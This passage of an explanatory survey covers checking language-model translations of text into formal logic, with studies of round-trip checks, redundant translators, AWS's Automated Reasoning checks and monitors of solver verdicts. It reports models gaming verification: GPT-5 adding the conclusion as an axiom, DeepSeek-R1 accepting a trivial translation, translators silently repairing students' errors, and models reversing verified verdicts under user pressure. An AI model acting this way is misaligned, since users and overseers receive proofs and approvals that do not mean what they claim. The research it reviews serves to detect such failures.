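| Model and test set | Method | Final code compiled | Correct, of answers with compiled code | Correct, of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, FOLIO | one pass | 98.2% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5, FOLIO | two stages | 81.6% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
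| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | one pass | 94.6% | 86.6% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, FOLIO | two stages | 85.7% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | one pass | 99.3% | 72.2% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5, Multi-LogiEval | two stages | 89.7% | 59.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | one pass | 97.3% | 70.5% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Multi-LogiEval | two stages | 95.3% | 65.7% | 82.8% |

Multi-LogiEval has no questions whose correct answer is "uncertain", so every "uncertain" answer counted as wrong. This explains how the models could be right on 72% of the problems overall but on 98% of those where they gave a definite answer.

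The researchers also tested the one-pass method by telling the model which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false", while allowing it to report failure. In another version, they hinted that a literal translation might not be enough and removed the example of a model reporting failure. Unless the premises contradict each other, no faithful translation supports proofs of both a claim and its negation. After the researchers excluded eight FOLIO problems with faulty premises or labels, the models proved both on at most four FOLIO problems in any condition. On Multi-LogiEval, they proved both on between 3 and 11 problems, partly because some of its questions are ambiguous. When told to prove the wrong answer, the models mostly reported failure.

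The hint did have some effect. Kim and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the translations behind 124 wrong definite answers from the one-pass method. It judged 17 of the 49 translations made with the hint unfaithful, and 12 of the 75 made without it. The most common fault, found in 11 of these 29 unfaithful translations, was an added piece of common knowledge.

The judge rated the other 95 translations as faithful, which is odd because a checked proof from faithful premises cannot establish a false conclusion. Some of these problems may be mislabeled or ambiguous. In others, the model's reported answer may differ from what it proved, or the judge may have missed a translation error.

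### What changed with two stages

With the work split into two stages, GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 cases, out of 909 runs. The researchers excluded two of these because the problems were faulty, and Claude Opus 4.5 classified the remaining 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the text | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the text or in common knowledge | 13 |
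| An axiom that made the premises contradictory | 12 |
| Another error | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

A proof is trivial when an axiom repeats the conclusion, much as in the earlier example where the language model gave the solver leave(ana) as its only premise. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. On 73 of the 88 affected problems, it added them in some runs but not others, and runs with added axioms took an average of 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for runs without them.

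DeepSeek-R1 altered the axioms in only two cases. Its errors were already in the formalization from the first stage. A FOLIO problem about the Olympics shows the difference between the models. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympic games. A solver needs a rule linking the two, for example that a country that won the most medals in a place also won the most at the event held there.

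GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about a place and the conclusion as a fact about an event. It couldn't prove the theorem, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. It answered "uncertain" and acknowledged that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a fact about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but answered "true". The test counted that answer as correct, and Claude Opus 4.5 did not flag the translation.

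Kim and colleagues conclude that separating the stages moves unfaithfulness elsewhere instead of removing it. GPT-5's additions are easy to find by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage. This comparison doesn't reveal DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, because both stages use the same wrong axiom.

The axioms in this experiment were locked only by an instruction, and the model could change them because the second stage returned the complete code, including the axioms. If a conventional program had copied the axioms from the first stage instead, it would have prevented all 107 additions, and GPT-5 would have had to find a real proof or give up. This change would not have addressed DeepSeek-R1's error.

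The design may also have encouraged the additions, because the second stage could not send the formalization back when a premise turned out to be missing or badly translated. The first stage also produced less stable translations than the single pass did. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 94% of the FOLIO problems with one pass, but on only 72% with two stages. The first stage translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with ∃ in one run and ∀ in another.

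Results worsened most on questions like Ana's, where the correct answer was "uncertain". Over the three runs on FOLIO, GPT-5 gave a definite answer to such questions 13 times with one pass and 90 times with two stages. DeepSeek-R1 did so 12 and 55 times, respectively.

### What the detection could miss

Kim and colleagues found that gaming was rare with one pass, but this covers only the gaming they could detect. They looked for wrong definite answers, proofs in both directions and changes between the stages. An unfaithful translation that leads to the expected answer shows none of these signs. They also examined a sample of correct answers, but caution that some correct answers may still come from unfaithful translations.

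The judge also made mistakes. When the researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand, they found six subtle errors it had missed and some cases where it had objected to a formula that was logically equivalent to the right one. In one FOLIO problem, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge accepted it. Anyone comparing the formula with the sentence could have spotted the error, but no proof checker could, because checking a proof in Lean doesn't involve what the predicate names mean in English.

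The experiment also tested only two models, and newer models have since overtaken both. Current models may add axioms or mistranslate premises at different rates, but a mistranslation shared by both stages would be just as hard to detect whichever model made it.

### A translator that repairs the user's mistakes

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the unfaithful translations made a proof easier to complete. A translator can also be unfaithful by improving on what the user wrote.

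*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks university students' proofs in linear algebra. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, and language models translate each step into Lean and try to prove it. The system then shows the student the result and, in English, how it interpreted the step. The researchers observed 23 students and had experts compare the steps with their translations. The experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (over 18%).

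Twelve of the unfaithful translations occurred because the student's mistake could not be expressed as a valid statement in Lean. Suppose A is a matrix, a table of numbers, with three rows and two columns, and a student writes AA instead of AᵀA, where Aᵀ (the transpose) is A with its rows and columns swapped. The product AᵀA exists, but AA does not, because the left matrix must have as many columns as the right one has rows. In Lean, the dimensions are part of what defines a matrix, so a statement containing AA does not compile.

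LeanSide then sends the error message to the language model, which tries again. The prompt includes an instruction to preserve the student's meaning even if it is wrong, but no version with AA can compile, so the loop can succeed only if the model changes the statement. The smallest change is to insert the missing transpose. Lean then verifies a step the student never wrote, and the system marks it green.

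If a student makes an ordinary false claim, such as 2 + 2 = 5, the translator can write exactly that in Lean, and the attempt to prove it will fail, as it should. But a product with mismatched dimensions cannot be written in Lean, so the faithful response would be to tell the student that the step could not be expressed and why.

Students often noticed the repairs, because the on-screen interpretation differed from what they had written. Their judgment matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps, and in 11 revisions a student found a mistake by seeing it corrected. In three cases students overlooked an unfaithful translation, and each time their next revision made no progress. Students tended to focus on steps with error messages and pass over the green ones. Most studied computer science and all were taking an advanced mathematics course, so other users might notice less.

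The translator also sometimes turned a student's vague step into a definite claim that was stronger than what the student meant.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured repairs on a much larger scale and called them "silent correction". They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model alter each one slightly to make it invalid. Other language models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had done so. The researchers translated both versions of each step into Lean and had a separate model try to prove or refute the translations. If the translation of an altered step can be proved, the translator has almost certainly repaired the step.

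Cornish and colleagues tested four translators trained specifically for this task, and all four often repaired invalid steps. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, also repaired the most incorrect ones on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the repairs are a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean code. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired invalid steps considerably less often. The test detects a repair only if the proving model can prove the repaired step, so the true rates may be higher.

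The repair does not always restore the original statement. In one step that relied on the equation 3ˣ = 5, the alteration replaced the number 45 with 51. Kimina, a translator, had correctly treated x as a real number in the original step, but it declared x a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition could never hold and the false conclusion followed automatically.

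Repairs matter most in systems meant to find mistakes. AWS's service, for example, checks answers drafted by a chatbot. Suppose a draft tells an employee that she may take leave because she *is* on probation. If the translator "corrects" this to ¬probation, the solver can return VALID, and the employee receives the original, wrong sentence marked as valid.

### What the text leaves unsaid

People leave out what they expect the reader to know. When Brunello and colleagues compared FOLIO's labels with the results Z3 derived from the dataset's formulas, the two disagreed 18% of the time. Most of these disagreements came from errors in the formulas, but in about 2% the label was right only if the reader added knowledge missing from the text.

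The students' proofs had similar gaps. A student might write P = UΣV, which splits a matrix into three factors, without stating that the letters stand for matrices or giving their dimensions. Everyone in the course would know this, but LeanSide's translator could treat the letters as ordinary numbers, and the system would then reject a valid step.

Suppose Ana writes: "I have worked here for 14 months, and my trial period ended in June." A strictly literal translator introduces a new predicate:

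trialEnded(ana)

Nothing connects this with probation, so the verdict stays "undetermined" and the assistant asks her a question she has just answered. A freer translator writes ¬probation(ana). That is almost certainly what she meant, but it is an inference, and it would be wrong if the company used "trial period" for something else. The Olympics problem is similar. The conclusion did not follow from GPT-5's literal translation, while DeepSeek-R1's freer translation made it trivial.

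The translator can avoid this choice by keeping Ana's words and stating the missing link as a premise of its own:

∀x (trialEnded(x) → ¬probation(x))

In their corrected version of FOLIO, Brunello and colleagues put the background knowledge that an answer requires in a separate field. The solver can then reach the verdict, and a reviewer can see exactly what the translator assumed.

Such links need care because they can be wrong even when they sound harmless. Tokyo has hosted the Summer Olympics twice, for example, and the country that won the most medals at one of those Games may not have done so at the other, so the rule about medals can fail. Kim and colleagues classify added common knowledge as fabrication even when it is true, which is a reasonable standard for testing what follows from a text. But an assistant that applied this standard strictly would be of little use with ordinary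 writing, because people normally leave common knowledge unstated.

### The effect of the formal language

The target language also affects how often the translation succeeds. In 2025 Beiser and colleagues had seven language models translate the same problems into four formal languages. Two were notations for first-order logic, one with the usual symbols (∀, →) and one in the plain-text style of NLTK, a Python toolkit, where a rule looks like `all x. (cat(x) -> animal(x))`. The other two were answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming, and Pyke's language of if-then rules.

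On ProntoQA and ProofWriter, averaged over all models and eight styles of prompt, the systems answered 65.3% of the questions correctly with first-order logic in the usual symbols, 60.4% with first-order logic in NLTK's notation, 53.9% with ASP and 45.8% with Pyke. The standard errors were between 2.5 and 2.9 percentage points, so the advantage of first-order logic over Pyke is well supported, but the gap between the two first-order notations could be chance.

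If that gap is real, it can only come from how the model writes the formulas, because a program converted the usual symbols into NLTK's notation and the same prover handled both. Beiser and colleagues split overall accuracy into two factors, the share of translations the solver could run and the share of those that gave the right answer. The usual symbols scored higher because more of the translations ran.

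The best formal language varied with the model. Llama-8B, a small model, averaged 54.9% with NLTK's notation but only 6.8% with ASP. DeepSeek-R1 did best with ASP, at 88.8%, when it could write up to 20,480 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, its average for first-order logic fell from 85.5% to 21.1%, a far bigger difference than any between languages for that model. Many of the differences within a single model were smaller than the margin of error, and most of the models were small even for 2025. The results give developers a reason to test several languages with the model they plan to use, but not a way to predict which will work best.

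Some languages cannot express some problems, so accuracy is not the only consideration in choosing one. Beiser and colleagues left Pyke and ASP out of the FOLIO tests because they found it practically impossible to encode FOLIO's problems in either. Other problems can be harder to express in first-order logic than in ASP. If Ana's company wants the assistant to assume that employees are not on probation unless its records show that they are, ASP can state that default in a single rule. In first-order logic, an engineer would have to add a premise that lists everyone on probation and states that nobody else is, and update it whenever the list changed.

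## Ways to check the translation, and what they cost

A solver can decide whether two formulas are equivalent, but it can't compare a formula with an English sentence. Most automatic checks therefore produce a second item, such as another formula or a small example, and compare the translated formula with it. These checks miss any error that affects both items in the same way.

### Translating the formula back into words

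In round-trip translation, a language model turns the formula back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses three separate calls to a language model. The first translates the original rule into a formula, the next turns that formula into English, and the last translates the new English into a second formula. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false.

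The researchers tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When the formulas differed, a language model looked for the first faulty step and the system redid it, up to three times. A small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another then compared each original rule with its English reconstruction. It found changes of meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often in rules that failed the equivalence check as in rules that passed. Passing the check is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that a formula is faithful to the original rule.

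Comparing the formulas can miss a mistranslation because the check doesn't use the original sentence after the first call. Suppose the first call drops the probation condition from Ana's policy. The second call writes "Employees who have worked at least 12 months may take parental leave", the third turns this into the same shortened formula, and the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the two formulas can agree without matching the text. If the second and third calls never made a mistake, every formula would pass, including the wrong ones.

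Clark and Katz observed this with small language models. They altered correct formulas from ProofWriter, for example by reversing an implication or removing a negation, and sent them through a round trip. The check accepted 90% of the correct formulas but also 78% of the altered ones. On longer sentences, it accepted less than 1% of the correct formulas because the small models lost information on nearly every trip.

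A system can instead compare the original English with the reconstruction, which would expose the missing condition if the comparison were good enough. *VeriTrans* (Liu and Srivastva, 2026) scores how many words the two texts share, giving rarer words more weight. With no filter, its system reaches the right verdict on 94.5% of 2,100 specifications. Keeping only those that score at least 75 out of 100 retains 68% of them, and about 94% of those lead to the right verdict, so the filter did not improve accuracy on this test. Shared words are a poor guide to meaning, since "Ana may take leave" and "Ana may not take leave" differ by one word. People can compare the texts better, and both LeanSide and Elemental Cognition's travel planner leave the comparison to the user.

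### Translating more than once

In redundant formalization, two or more translators each turn the original text into formulas, and a solver compares the results. If one translator drops the probation condition and another keeps it, the formulas differ and the system can decline to answer (abstention).

Suppose two translators are each wrong on 10% of sentences and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sentences, and their formulas for these agree if each sentence has only one reading. Both are wrong on 1% of sentences. If they make the same mistake on 30% of those, they also agree on 0.3% of all sentences. The system accepts the sentences on which they agree, so its coverage, the share of sentences it accepts, is 81.3%. About 0.4% of the accepted formulas are wrong (0.3 / 81.3), so selective accuracy, the accuracy on accepted sentences, is 99.6%, compared with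 90% for either translator alone.

Now suppose that the errors coincide completely, so that whenever one translator makes a mistake, the other makes the same one. They always agree, the system accepts everything, and 10% of the accepted formulas are wrong. The second translator has doubled the cost without exposing a single error. Most real pairs should fall somewhere in between:

| Chance that the second translator is wrong when the first is | Chance of the same mistake when both are wrong | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
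|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 30% | 81.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 86.5% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 89.5% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Checks further down the table have wider coverage but are less reliable. A developer who sees two translators agree more often can't tell from that alone whether they have become more accurate or more similar.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more correlated in their errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least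 one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Using models from different companies does not always prevent shared errors. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six of 46 science questions that all four models, from two companies, got wrong.

A formula can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so translators should make the same mistake less often. They can still do so often enough for a vote to select a wrong formula, as Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*.

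Their formulas describe what a program should do. One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. The model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 formulas for this task. Five were correct, but eight wrongly allowed −1 even when such a position exists. A system that picks the most common formula would choose this wrong one and then approve faulty programs.

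Dai and colleagues try to keep a model from making the same error twice by having it write each formula in two notations. For each task, a program cuts sample formulas into pieces, which become the vocabulary of two small languages. It chooses the cuts so that the same formula has a different structure in each language, so the model can't reuse the structure of its first answer. The system accepts a formula only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The share of accepted formulas that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best alternative on one set of programming tasks, and 42.9% higher on another.

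Disagreement between translations can also show that the text is ambiguous. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. For 12 requirements, the five formulas were not all equivalent. One requirement gave a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the formulas differed on whether the range included its limits. The solver returned 33°C and 40°C as the disputed values, and the language model reworded the requirement until all five translations matched. A person still has to confirm the new wording, because the model may have settled on a meaning the engineers did not intend. The method also misses an ambiguity if the model picks the same reading all five times.

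### Testing the formula on small cases

People often find examples easier to judge than general rules. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025) use examples to check translations. For each condition in a problem, a language model gives one example that should be possible and one that should not, and a solver checks whether the formula allows the first and rules out the second.

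In one problem from a law school admission test, Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation used ∃ where it needed ∀, so it required only that there be *some* type they don't both repair. The language model gave an example that the original condition rules out, in which both women repair televisions. The solver found that the faulty formula allowed this example, which exposed the error.

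The examples determine how much such a test detects. The table shows the results for three cases under the correct rule for Ana's policy and under the two faulty versions from earlier, one without the probation condition and one with the arrow reversed.

| Case | Should be | Correct rule | Probation dropped | Arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months, off probation, may take leave | possible | possible | possible | possible |
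| 14 months, off probation, may not take leave | impossible | impossible | impossible | possible |
| 14 months, on probation, may not take leave | possible | possible | impossible | possible |

The first two cases are the most obvious pair to choose, and they reveal the reversed arrow, but only the third reveals the missing condition. Raza and Milic-Frayling's system writes its examples from the translator's comment on the formula, so if the comment also omits probation, nothing would lead the system to generate the third case.

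With GPT-4, the system verified from 21.7% of the questions on the law school test to 75.2% on ProofWriter. Between 94% and 100% of the verified answers were right by the original labels, and all were right after the researchers corrected errors in the test sets. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the system verified no questions on two of the five sets and passed five wrong answers on the other three. In one of these, GPT-3.5 had translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the example. In another, it had merged "nice" and "kind" into a single predicate, and no example described someone who was one but not the other.

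### Proving two different answers

Another check is possible for mathematics problems that have only one answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to the same formal problem, the formal problem can't match the original. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call their method joint proof because one call to a trained model handles all the candidate answers together.

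In one example, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there are 3 children. The translator left out the 4 and wrote only that the number of children divides 12. Lean then accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. Because the problem has only one answer, this exposed the error without anyone having to judge whether the translation matched the English.

Lin and colleagues tested formal versions that three openly available translators had written for 626 problems. Across all runs, they flagged 225 formal versions, or 6.1%. They flagged 1.8% of those written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Two language models acting as judges agreed that 187 of the 225 were unfaithful. Both judges called 17 others faithful, but reversed all 17 judgments when told that Lean had accepted two answers.

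These percentages are minimums, because the method needs proofs of two different answers and the main runs found a proof of at least one answer for only 46% of the formal problems. The method can't flag a mistranslation that has exactly one answer, such as a version of the candy problem in which each child gets 3. It helps little with Ana's policy, since a rule without the probation condition still gives only one answer to her question.

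### Amazon's system

Automated Reasoning checks, the AWS service from Ana's example, combines human review with redundant formalization. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works and how it performed in tests. The first version, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, appeared in November 2025.

The service translates the policy in advance. A language model writes variables and rules for each section of the document, and a program then merges variables with similar descriptions. A fixed template turns the rules into "if … then" sentences for experts to review, so no language model can misword them. The software also warns about contradictory rules and can generate test cases with a solver. If an expert disagrees with the result of a generated case, the error must be in the rules, because the case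 was not translated from English.

When a chatbot drafts an answer, three language models separately translate the question and the draft into premises and a conclusion, using the policy's variables. The solver then calculates what share of the three translations support each claim. By default, the service abstains and reports the translation as ambiguous unless all three support the claim. If they agree, the solver checks the claim against the policy and returns one of the verdicts described earlier, such as VALID or SATISFIABLE.

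An example in the paper shows why a solver is useful here. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough money. Admission costs $35.75 with the usual senior discount, the processing fee and tax. But the park also sells credits worth a dollar for 60 cents each, and using 15 of them brings the total down to $35.34, even though they reduce the senior discount. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct, while the solver returned SATISFIABLE with one scenario for each outcome.

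An and colleagues tested the service on 563 pairs of questions and answers about published documents, some of which they had altered to make the answer wrong or incomplete. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and no expert had reviewed the rules. They define soundness as

1 − (number of wrong VALID results) / (number of all decisions).

This is a measured rate, unlike the logical soundness of a solver. There were 10 wrong VALID results, so soundness was 99.4%. The same counts also answer other questions:

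| Question | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How many decisions were wrong approvals? | 10 of 1,689 | 0.6% |
| How many statements that were not valid did the service approve? | 10 of 558 | 1.8% |
| How many VALID results were wrong? | 10 of 179 | 5.6% |
| How many valid statements did the service fail to confirm? | 962 of 1,131 | 85.1% |

A program that never returned VALID would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall, the share of valid statements confirmed. They chose soundness because companies that run chatbots want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. An employee who has just received a VALID result needs to know how often such results are wrong, which was 5.6% of the time.

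Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, used as a judge without a solver, confirmed 55.0% of the valid statements on this test, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong. The service confirmed 14.9% of the valid statements, and its approvals were only slightly more reliable.

Cross-checking helped less than it would have if the translators' errors were independent. With a single translator, 27 of 344 approvals were wrong (7.8%). Requiring three to agree reduced this to 5.6% but almost halved the number of valid statements confirmed. One likely reason for the small improvement is that all three translators rely on the same unreviewed rules, so a faulty rule can produce a wrong VALID even when they agree.

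AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a VALID result covers only what the policy's variables can express. In its example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the claim may come out as VALID. Adding more translators would not help, because they all use the same variables.

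Human review can correct both kinds of fault. In a case study on an airline's refund policy, several person-hours of review raised the share of valid statements confirmed from 25.0% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test was small (62 cases), and the reviewers had used some of the cases while revising the rules. They also had to settle questions the policy did not answer, such as whether a passenger who flew after a five-hour delay could still claim a refund.

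In An and colleagues' test, AWS's Automated Reasoning checks service recognized 14.9% of correct responses. The service's ordinary accuracy, counting every result other than VALID as a rejection, was 42.4%, and only its soundness was near 99%. AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its product announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and most readers would take this to mean that the service recognizes up to 99% of correct responses. Customers should not plan around that figure, though it may come from another test, since the announcement came out before An and colleagues' paper and doesn't define its measure.

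### FOL-Proof

Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, compares the language model's formula with translations made without a language model. It produces these using the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules for English that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar can leave open which quantifier governs which, so a second program lists the permitted arrangements, and fixed rules turn each one into a formula. For the language model's formula φ and each derived formula ψ, the solver Z3 tests whether ¬(φ ↔ ψ) can be true. If it cannot, the two are equivalent.

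The check has four possible outcomes:

- **Certified:** the formula is equivalent to at least one derived reading.
- **Not derivable:** the search covered every reading the tool supports, and none matched.
- **Abstain:** the search was incomplete, the sentence contained an unsupported construction, or the solver returned "unknown".
- **Invalid candidate:** the formula itself is malformed, for example because it contains a variable that no quantifier governs.

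Clark and Katz used the check as a filter in front of a rule-based reasoner. Three small language models translated each problem, and the system answered only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. A comparison version used the first formula that ran, without checking it.

| Test set | Coverage with certification | Selective accuracy | Coverage without a check | Selective accuracy |
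|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 25.5% | 100% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| RuleTaker | 70.2% | 100% | 96.5% | 88.4% |
| PrOntoQA | 56.7% | 100% | 51.9% | 98.6% |

On PrOntoQA, certification even raised coverage, because it helped the system choose a usable formula from among the three models' attempts.

The researchers also had the language model try to repair 500 rejected formulas, with up to three attempts each. When they told the model only that its formula had been rejected, it produced a certified one in 4.8% of cases. A short diagnosis of the error raised the rate to 22.8%. Showing the model the grammar's closest readings raised the rate to 62.6%, but the model could then succeed by copying one of the formulas it was shown.

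Certification is reliable only if a reader would accept every reading the grammar derives, and sometimes a reader would not. On PrOntoQA, FOL-Proof certified 42 formulas that treated sentences of the form "As are not B" as "not every A is a B". On that reading, "Cats are not dogs" would be true if just one cat were not a dog. The system also depends on conventions that Clark and Katz chose for each test set with a language model's help, such as whether "the cat" names one particular animal.

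The perfect scores come from test sets written in simple, regular English. FOL-Proof could not certify Ana's policy. Its logic has no functions, so it can't express months(x) ≥ 12, and it doesn't support words like "may".

### How much coverage to give up

In the example with two independent translators, using the first translator alone gives 90 right formulas and 10 wrong ones per 100 sentences. Requiring the two to agree leaves 81 right, 0.3 wrong and 18.7 without an accepted formula. The check therefore prevents 9.7 errors but adds 18.7 abstentions, which is worthwhile if an error is more than about twice as bad as an abstention. On ProofWriter, FOL-Proof's filter prevented about 13 wrong answers per 100 questions but added 64 abstentions, so it is worthwhile only if an error is nearly five times as bad as an abstention.

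Coverage, like the chance of translating every premise correctly, shrinks as problems grow. If each sentence has an 81.3% chance of passing, ten independent sentences all pass only about 13% of the time. This is why a single uncertified premise lowers coverage so much in FOL-Proof. Low coverage matters less for a policy that a company translates once, because a person can settle each disputed rule and every later question benefits. A user's message is new each time, so an abstention means asking the user or passing the question to staff. Checking also takes time. An and colleagues report an average of 5 to 15 seconds per answer for the AWS service, and AWS charges for every request, including those that end in abstention.

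Better translators change how useful a check is, and some checks are affected more than others. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.2 judged whether Lean translations matched the original mathematics. For six of seven older translation systems, between 71% and 100% of the translations it rejected had real errors. It also rejected 25 translations by GPT-6 Astra and 29 by Claude Opus 5.5, but a review found real errors in only one of the 25 and three of the 29. The review misses about one error in six, but correcting for that would not change these results much.

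As translation improves, a larger share of a judge's rejections can be mistaken. Suppose a judge detects every error but also rejects 10% of correct translations. If 30% of the translations are wrong, it rejects 30 wrong and 7 correct ones per 100. If only 1% are wrong, it rejects 1 wrong translation and about 10 correct ones. Comparing two independent translators avoids this problem because they disagree less often as they improve. With error rates of 1% each, they disagree on about 2% of sentences, so the system abstains about twice for each error it prevents.

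## How the result is put into words

Even if the translation is right and the solver returns a correct verdict, the system has to turn that verdict into a sentence. The sentence is faithful if it states the conclusion the verdict implies.

This definition covers only the conclusion, but most answers contain more. Suppose the verdict on Ana's leave is "undetermined" and she reads, "The policy does not settle this, because you have not worked here long enough." The conclusion is right but the explanation is wrong, since her 14 months are enough. She might wait for months when she only needed to mention her probation status. Even if both are correct, the wording can mislead her by implying something the policy doesn't support.

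### How often models misreport a verdict

Huang and Deng tested narration separately from the other steps. They gave small random formulas to five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, along with Z3's verdict on each formula, which they had confirmed by an independent check. Each model had to explain the result, then end with one line repeating the verdict and another stating the conclusion. "Unsat" meant that a certain property held, and "sat" meant that it did not.

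Under neutral conditions, the models reversed the conclusion in 4 of 240 answers, all from Llama-3.1-8B. Misleading text near the verdict raised the rate to 61%, or to 14% if the prompt warned the model about such text.

In a separate test, the user pressed for the opposite of the verified verdict. Llama contradicted the verdict in 62% of cases, Qwen in 23% and Gemma in 17%, while gpt-oss never did. The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, tried to solve the formula itself instead of reporting the verdict, and usually ran out of time. An employee who feels sure she qualifies for leave could easily press a company's assistant in the same way.

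All five models are small, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The near-perfect result under neutral conditions also comes from an easy task. It had only two verdicts, so no model could repeat the narrator's mistake in Ana's case of treating "undetermined" as "no".

### Why checking the quoted verdict is not enough

A developer could add a monitor, a program that compares each answer with the solver's output and blocks the wrong ones. A monitor that checked only the verdict quoted in the answer would miss 57% of the answers that misleading text had reversed, because in those the model quoted the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion.

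In this example, the question is whether the policy guarantees Ana leave, and the solver returns "sat", which means "no". The table shows how three possible monitors treat three answers.

| Answer | Compares quoted verdict with solver's verdict | Compares conclusion with quoted verdict | Compares conclusion with solver's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The result is sat, so the policy does not guarantee you leave." | accepts | accepts | accepts |
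| "The result is sat, so the policy guarantees you leave." | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| "The result is unsat, so the policy guarantees you leave." | rejects | accepts | rejects |

A monitor that checks only the quoted verdict finds "sat" in both the answer and the solver's output, whether the answer then refuses leave or promises it. It can't reject the false promise without also rejecting the correct refusal. A monitor that checks only whether the answer is consistent with itself can miss a misquoted verdict, because an answer can misquote the solver and still be consistent. Huang and Deng prove that a monitor needs both the stated conclusion and the solver's verdict to catch every reversal without false alarms.

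To make that comparison, the monitor has to compute which conclusion the verdict implies. A program that can do this can also print the conclusion itself. Conversely, a program that can print the right conclusion can serve as a monitor by comparing that conclusion with the model's answer. A program can therefore detect every error in exactly the cases where it can correct every error, namely when it can compute the answer from the verdict. If Ana asks whether she *should* take leave this year, no verdict about her eligibility determines the answer, so a monitor has nothing to compare the model's answer with.

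In practice, printing is easier than monitoring. The proofs assume that a program can identify the conclusion in an answer, which was easy in the experiment because it used two fixed lines. But an ordinary reply might be "You've put in the time, so there is very little standing in your way." A program would need another language model to decide whether that means "yes", and that model could be wrong too.

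### Printing the conclusion

Ana's assistant needs only five fixed sentences to report every result the solver can return:

| Solver's result | Printed conclusion |
|---|---|
| follows | Yes, you may take parental leave under the policy. |
| is contradicted | No, you may not take parental leave under the policy. |
| undetermined | The policy and the facts you have given do not settle this. |
| the premises contradict each other | The policy or the facts contain a contradiction, which a member of staff has to resolve. |
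| unknown | The system could not work out an answer. |

With such a table, narration can't reverse the conclusion, and the answer is correct if the formalization and the verdict are. A developer can still get the table wrong, for example by printing "No" for "undetermined", and the program will repeat the mistake for every employee in Ana's position. But a person can check all five sentences once, in advance, which isn't possible for everything a language model will write.

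The program can also use fixed wording to ask for a missing fact. It compares the two scenarios that led to the "undetermined" verdict and finds that they differ on whether Ana is on probation. Scenarios can also differ on facts that don't affect the verdict, so the program has the solver confirm that adding "Ana is not on probation" changes the verdict to "follows". It then prints the question the developer wrote for that variable, such as "Are you on probation?"

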